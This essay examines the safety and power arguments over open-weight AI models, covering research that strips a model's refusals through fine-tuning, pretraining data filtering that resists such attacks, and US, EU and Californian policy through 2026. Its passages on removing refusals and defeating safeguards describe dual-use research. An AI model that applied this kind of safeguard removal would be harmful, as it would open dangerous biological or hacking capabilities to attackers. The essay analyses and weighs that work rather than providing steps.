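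The altered model beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of the company's biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the open-weight DeepSeek-R1. The extra hacking practice barely helped, and every model failed to break into simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the altered model stayed below "High" capability. In biology, "High" means being able to give novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat.

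OpenAI was judging its own product, but the method was a real advance. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the released model refused harmful requests, which is little evidence of what it will do after someone removes the refusals.

Wallace and colleagues also identified a weakness in relying on marginal risk. If each new open-weight model is 5% more useful to an attacker than the best one already available, every release looks harmless by comparison, but after fifteen releases attackers have a tool about twice as useful as the one they started with. They therefore advised developers to consider absolute risk too, and warned that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

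That warning has become more pressing. In July 2025, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT Agent, a closed product, as High in biology. Anthropic had already added protections to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make weapons. Open-weight models now trail closed ones by months. Unless biology is an exception, people can probably download models today that are at least as capable as the ones that worried those companies in 2025. None of these experiments shows that such a model has helped anybody build a weapon, but developers can no longer justify a release near the frontier with results from 2024 or 2025.

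### Safeguards that survive release

If users can remove refusals, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a project led by EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Omidyar Network has funded EleutherAI, though perhaps not for this study.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. An automatic filter searched the training text for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest version discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed about 8% of the main training set. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a second program, which restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

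The filtered models had much less knowledge of the dangerous topics and did as well as before on unrelated ones. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore that knowledge by fine-tuning the models for up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtering still resisted this training, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps.

This protection has a major limitation, because a filtered model can still use dangerous information if somebody supplies it in the request or connects the model to a search engine. A second technique, which scrambles the model's processing of harmful material, helped with this, but attacks that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents defeated every defence in the study.

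It is also unclear how well filtering would work in much larger models. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data for gpt-oss and saw no obvious effect, though halving the data is a far weaker measure than removing it. Filtering would probably suit biology better than hacking, since most customers can do without advanced virology but want a model that can program.

The second Columbia Convening approached safety from the point of view of people who build products on open models. Mozilla and Columbia brought together more than 45 people for it in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, and François, Péran and colleagues (2025) published the results in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. Shivkumar is not a listed author, so the paper is not evidence of his views.

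François and colleagues mapped the available tools at five stages: collecting data, tuning a model, filtering its inputs and outputs, evaluating it, and monitoring it in use. Closed models usually come with some filters, but a company using an open model has to find and combine its own. The group found many overlapping tools that often didn't work together, few tools for monitoring models in use, and no open test designed specifically for child safety. Most content filters handled only text, chiefly in English.

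Their research agenda had five priorities: involving affected communities in designing safeguards, better content filters, shared safety tools, protections for AI agents that act on a user's behalf, and a broader account of harm. Columbia and Mozilla have since launched ROOST, which builds free safety software.

This work should make open models safer when used by well-meaning companies, which account for most use. But it does little to answer Seger and colleagues, because better filters won't stop people who choose not to install them. The group behind the work also focused on unintended harm and misuse by people with limited skills, and explicitly left highly capable attacks for separate discussion.

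### Who has to prove what?

Supporters of openness can reasonably say that secrecy harms safety too. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could study how filtering changes them, and researchers who examine a model's internal workings need its weights. Even Seger and colleagues accepted this, though they doubted that outsiders had the computing power to make much use of the largest models.

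But outside scrutiny mostly improves the next model, and doesn't make a dangerous model that people have already downloaded any safer. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an assessment by an international panel of experts, says in a passage that O'Brien and colleagues quote that open weights let researchers around the world find and address flaws, but that once the weights are public there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback" of the copies. Scrutiny can offset that only if defenders use what they learn faster than attackers do. That is plausible for software flaws, which companies can patch, but much less so for biological weapons, because vaccines and protective equipment take far longer to produce and distribute than a set of weights.

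The remaining dispute is about what to do before good evidence exists. Kapoor and colleagues propose a test that, in practice, leaves most of the work to people who warn of a danger, because they must show that an open model would add to it. Seger and colleagues want developers to assess the risk before release, including what attackers could do by fine-tuning, and governments to enforce this when the stakes are high enough.

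For models near the frontier, the second position seems stronger. Before release, only the developer has the weights, so outsiders can't run the kind of test Wallace and colleagues ran. If they wait for evidence of harm, they will get it only after the weights have been released and can't be recalled.

The burden shouldn't be unlimited, though. Nobody can prove that a general-purpose model will never help a criminal, and a rule requiring such proof would in effect ban open release and leave the best models with a few companies. Even a reasonable test might cost more than a university or non-profit can afford, which would favour large developers unless public bodies did some of the testing. Holding back a model also achieves little if people can already download others that are just as capable.

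Basdevant and colleagues ask whether experts should assess open models before release, and describe proposals for outside audits without endorsing any. Shivkumar's signature therefore doesn't show who he thinks should bear the burden of proof.

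## How did the argument fare in the policy debate of 2023 to 2025?

In the autumn of 2023, it looked possible that governments would restrict the release of powerful models. President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October, and Britain opened an international summit on AI safety two days later. Mozilla published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* on 31 October, and 1,821 people eventually signed it.

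The signatories accepted that criminals can abuse open models and that careless companies can deploy them badly. But they thought closed technology carried the same risks, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that tight, proprietary control is the only protection against large-scale harm "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Their main worry about power was that the wrong rules, adopted in a hurry, could concentrate it and hurt competition.

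LeCun of Meta signed, as did the digital ministers of France and Taiwan and Amba Kak of AI Now, whose colleague West had argued that summer that openness can entrench companies like Meta. The signatories admitted that they disagreed about how developers should release open source AI, which helps explain how so many could agree on the text. Its safety argument was weak, because the fact that people abuse closed models doesn't show whether releasing weights adds to the danger, and the signatories didn't distinguish the models of 2023 from more capable ones. Politicians could at least see that opposition to restrictions went well beyond companies with models to give away.

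Shivkumar is not among the 82 signatories listed first. Eight of the people who later signed the 2024 paper with him are.

### Washington asks for evidence

Biden's order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, but on open weights it asked only for a study. It gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and report on the risks, benefits and possible rules. The job went to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the department that advises the president on telecoms and internet policy.

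NTIA published its questions on 26 February 2024, three days before the Columbia Convening, and submissions closed on 27 March. The paper that Shivkumar signed appeared in May, too late for any submission to cite.

The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group that Omidyar Network has supported, submitted one of the fuller statements of the argument about power. CDT (2024) warned that a few closed developers could end up deciding what knowledge and opinions people can get from AI. It also worried about "algorithmic monoculture", where many organisations rely on the same system. If most employers screened job applicants with one model, a person it scored unfairly low might be turned away everywhere. Open weights would help with this only if organisations chose different models, and they could instead all download the same one.

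CDT conceded that Android had strengthened Google, but thought Apple and Microsoft would be harder to dislodge without challengers like Android. On safety, it wanted better research into marginal risk before any broad regulation. It also said the First Amendment's protection of free speech might limit what the government could do about open models.

### Where the camps had converged

By the summer of 2024 some leading opponents in the debate had moved closer together. That April the Carnegie Endowment's technology and international affairs programme, where Shivkumar is now a nonresident scholar, had brought experts to Bellagio in Italy. Eighteen of them signed the resulting statement, though Shivkumar did not. The signatories included Seger, who had led the main paper against releasing the most capable models, and Aviya Skowron of EleutherAI, who had signed Mozilla's statement. Staff of Anthropic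 and Meta also signed.

In *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024) agreed that open and closed models both had a legitimate and lasting place. They knew of no harms that outweighed the apparent benefits for the vast majority of models released by then. They also had seen no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model that it clearly shouldn't have. But they accepted that some future models, and perhaps a few existing ones, might call for "precautionary friction", such as staged release.

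Supporters of openness conceded that some models might be too dangerous to release, while those who feared it accepted that open models were here to stay. The signatories also wanted developers to weigh marginal benefits as well as marginal risks, which went beyond the test Kapoor and colleagues had proposed.

The group was less sure who should make release decisions. Bateman and colleagues observed that a small number of for-profit companies had made most of the important ones, largely in private. They listed 17 questions for further work. The group agreed most easily about models that people had already used for a year without disaster, and did not settle where to draw the line for the next ones.

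NTIA published its report a week later, on 30 July, and took much the same position. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. NTIA used marginal risk as its test, as Kapoor and colleagues had urged. It also listed spreading market control beyond a few large developers as a benefit of openness.

NTIA advised monitoring the technology and holding off on restrictions. It said officials should collect evidence about what models can do, compare it with warning levels set for each kind of risk, and act if a model crossed one, perhaps by limiting access to a class of models or strengthening defences elsewhere. NTIA would therefore have changed its advice if it had good evidence that open weights added a serious danger, without waiting for a disaster.

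The defenders of openness prevailed on policy in 2024, though their critics secured the principle that it might change. That outcome depended on somebody doing the monitoring, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, less than six months after the report.

### Brussels and Sacramento

The EU went further than NTIA and wrote into law a distinction between ordinary and highly capable open models. Its AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, partly exempts open source models from the rules for general-purpose AI. To qualify, a developer must publish the model's weights and information about its architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model.

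| Duty | Ordinary open source model | Other ordinary model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators and for companies building on the model | Exempt | Required | Required |
| Copyright policy and public summary of the training content | Required | Required | Required |
| Testing for serious risks, reducing them, reporting incidents and securing the model | Not required | Not required | Required |

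The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, the most capable open-weight model when it was released that July, took nearly four times as many. In guidance a year later, the European Commission said that a licence doesn't qualify as open source if it bans commercial use or, like Llama's, requires companies with very many users to get separate permission.

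EU lawmakers evidently thought that publishing a model reduces the need for some paperwork but doesn't make a highly capable model less dangerous. Seger and colleagues' reasoning prevailed for the most capable models, although the Act does not forbid releasing them.

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train. Developers would have had to plan for catastrophic misuse, and the state could have sued them if they failed to take reasonable care. Opponents feared that a company such as Meta would stop releasing model weights if it could be held liable for what others did with modified copies.

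The bill partly addressed this objection. A developer's duty to be able to shut a model down did not extend to copies outside its control, and anyone who spent more than $10 million on fine-tuning a large model would have taken over responsibility for the result. The insurance firm with its few thousand summaries would have spent far less than that. But the original developer could still have been held responsible in the case that worried people most, where somebody removes a model's refusals through cheap fine-tuning.

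Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. Supporters of openness got the result they wanted, but Newsom did not adopt their argument. His main objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller model used in a risky setting might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans. It does not ban releasing weights. It set up a body to plan a public computing cluster, a provision that bears more directly on concentrated power than anything in the dispute over liability.

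### A definition that left safety out

The Open Source Initiative settled on its definition of open source AI in October 2024. The definition requires developers to share the weights, the code used to train and run the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They don't have to share the data itself. Meta thought the definition was too strict, while some open source campaigners thought it was too weak because nobody can fully study or rebuild a model without its data.

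The Initiative found that Pythia met the standard and Llama 2 did not. BLOOM would have qualified with a different licence. Its developers had released it under terms that forbid certain harmful uses, a practice that CDT had described as a response to safety concerns. But the Initiative requires freedom to use a system for any purpose, as it has long done for software, so these restrictions disqualify the model. The "open source" label is therefore a poor guide to whether a release is safe, and a regulator who rewarded the label would discourage one safeguard, though a fairly weak one.

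### The argument changes in 2025

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration announced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it again favoured openness by exempting weights that a developer had already published. The Trump administration dropped the whole scheme in May.

By then the Chinese company DeepSeek had changed the debate by releasing the weights of DeepSeek-R1 on 20 January, the day that Trump took office and revoked Biden's order. Americans had usually discussed open weights as a decision for their own companies. Now a rule that bound only American developers could leave the world downloading Chinese models instead. The release made restrictions look less effective and more harmful to the country that imposed them, though it didn't show that R1 was safe to release. Within days, Altman said that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history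 about open source.

The argument about power drew its strongest support at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries signed a declaration that called for AI to be open and safe and for governments to avoid market concentration. The United States and Britain refused to sign. France and several philanthropies also launched Current AI, a partnership to fund public datasets, open source tools and ways of holding AI developers to account. It began with $400 million and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. By comparison, OpenAI and its partners had announced plans three weeks earlier to spend up to $500 billion on data centres.

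Current AI's founder, Martin Tisné, runs the AI Collaborative, which belongs to the Omidyars' wider group of philanthropic organisations. This links the partnership to Omidyar Network, but it isn't evidence of anything Shivkumar did.

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which told the government to encourage open-source and open-weight models. The plan noted that start-ups could use these models without depending on a closed developer, and that businesses could keep sensitive data to themselves. It also proposed improving the market for computing time, because cloud companies often demanded long contracts that academics and start-ups couldn't afford. These points resemble the argument for dispersing power, but the plan's larger purpose was for American models to become the world's standard before Chinese ones did.

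It left developers to decide whether to release a model, an arrangement Seger and colleagues had objected to. The US government supported openness mainly as a way to compete with China, and did not commit to breaking up the companies that control chips and cloud computing.

### The rules in late 2026

American policy still treats open-weight models more leniently than closed ones. In August 2026 the White House showed companies a voluntary scheme for testing the hacking abilities of the most advanced models before release. The scheme would exempt open-weight models, according to three people familiar with the policy cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The government had no plans to publish it. According to American press reports relayed in Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), an exempt model might still face review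 later if its abilities increased sharply.

The exemption makes some sense while open models are weaker, but it may not be safe for long. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's estimate that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed models in hacking. On that estimate, if a closed model were advanced enough to need testing in August 2026, an untested open-weight model would match its hacking ability between December 2026 and March 2027. Testing the closed model would still give defenders some warning.

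Six companies have since promised the White House they would hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The six include Meta and Nvidia, which both release open weights, but not Amazon, which makes Ergo. The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Washington has been tougher on Chinese models, though it had not banned them by October. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes bans on government purchases and efforts to build up American alternatives. A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

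Other bills could matter much more to open developers. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three that would give a new federal regulator power to block dangerous models. One, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before the release of any advanced model. Since nobody can recall published weights, the regulator would probably be stricter with open releases. None of the three is law, but software companies seem to see a threat. In early December, their trade group was urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).

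The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can inspect a model, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). These powers matter most for open-weight models above the systemic-risk threshold, whose developers get no exemption. The Commission could stop European cloud companies from offering such a model, but it could not stop people from running copies they already have.
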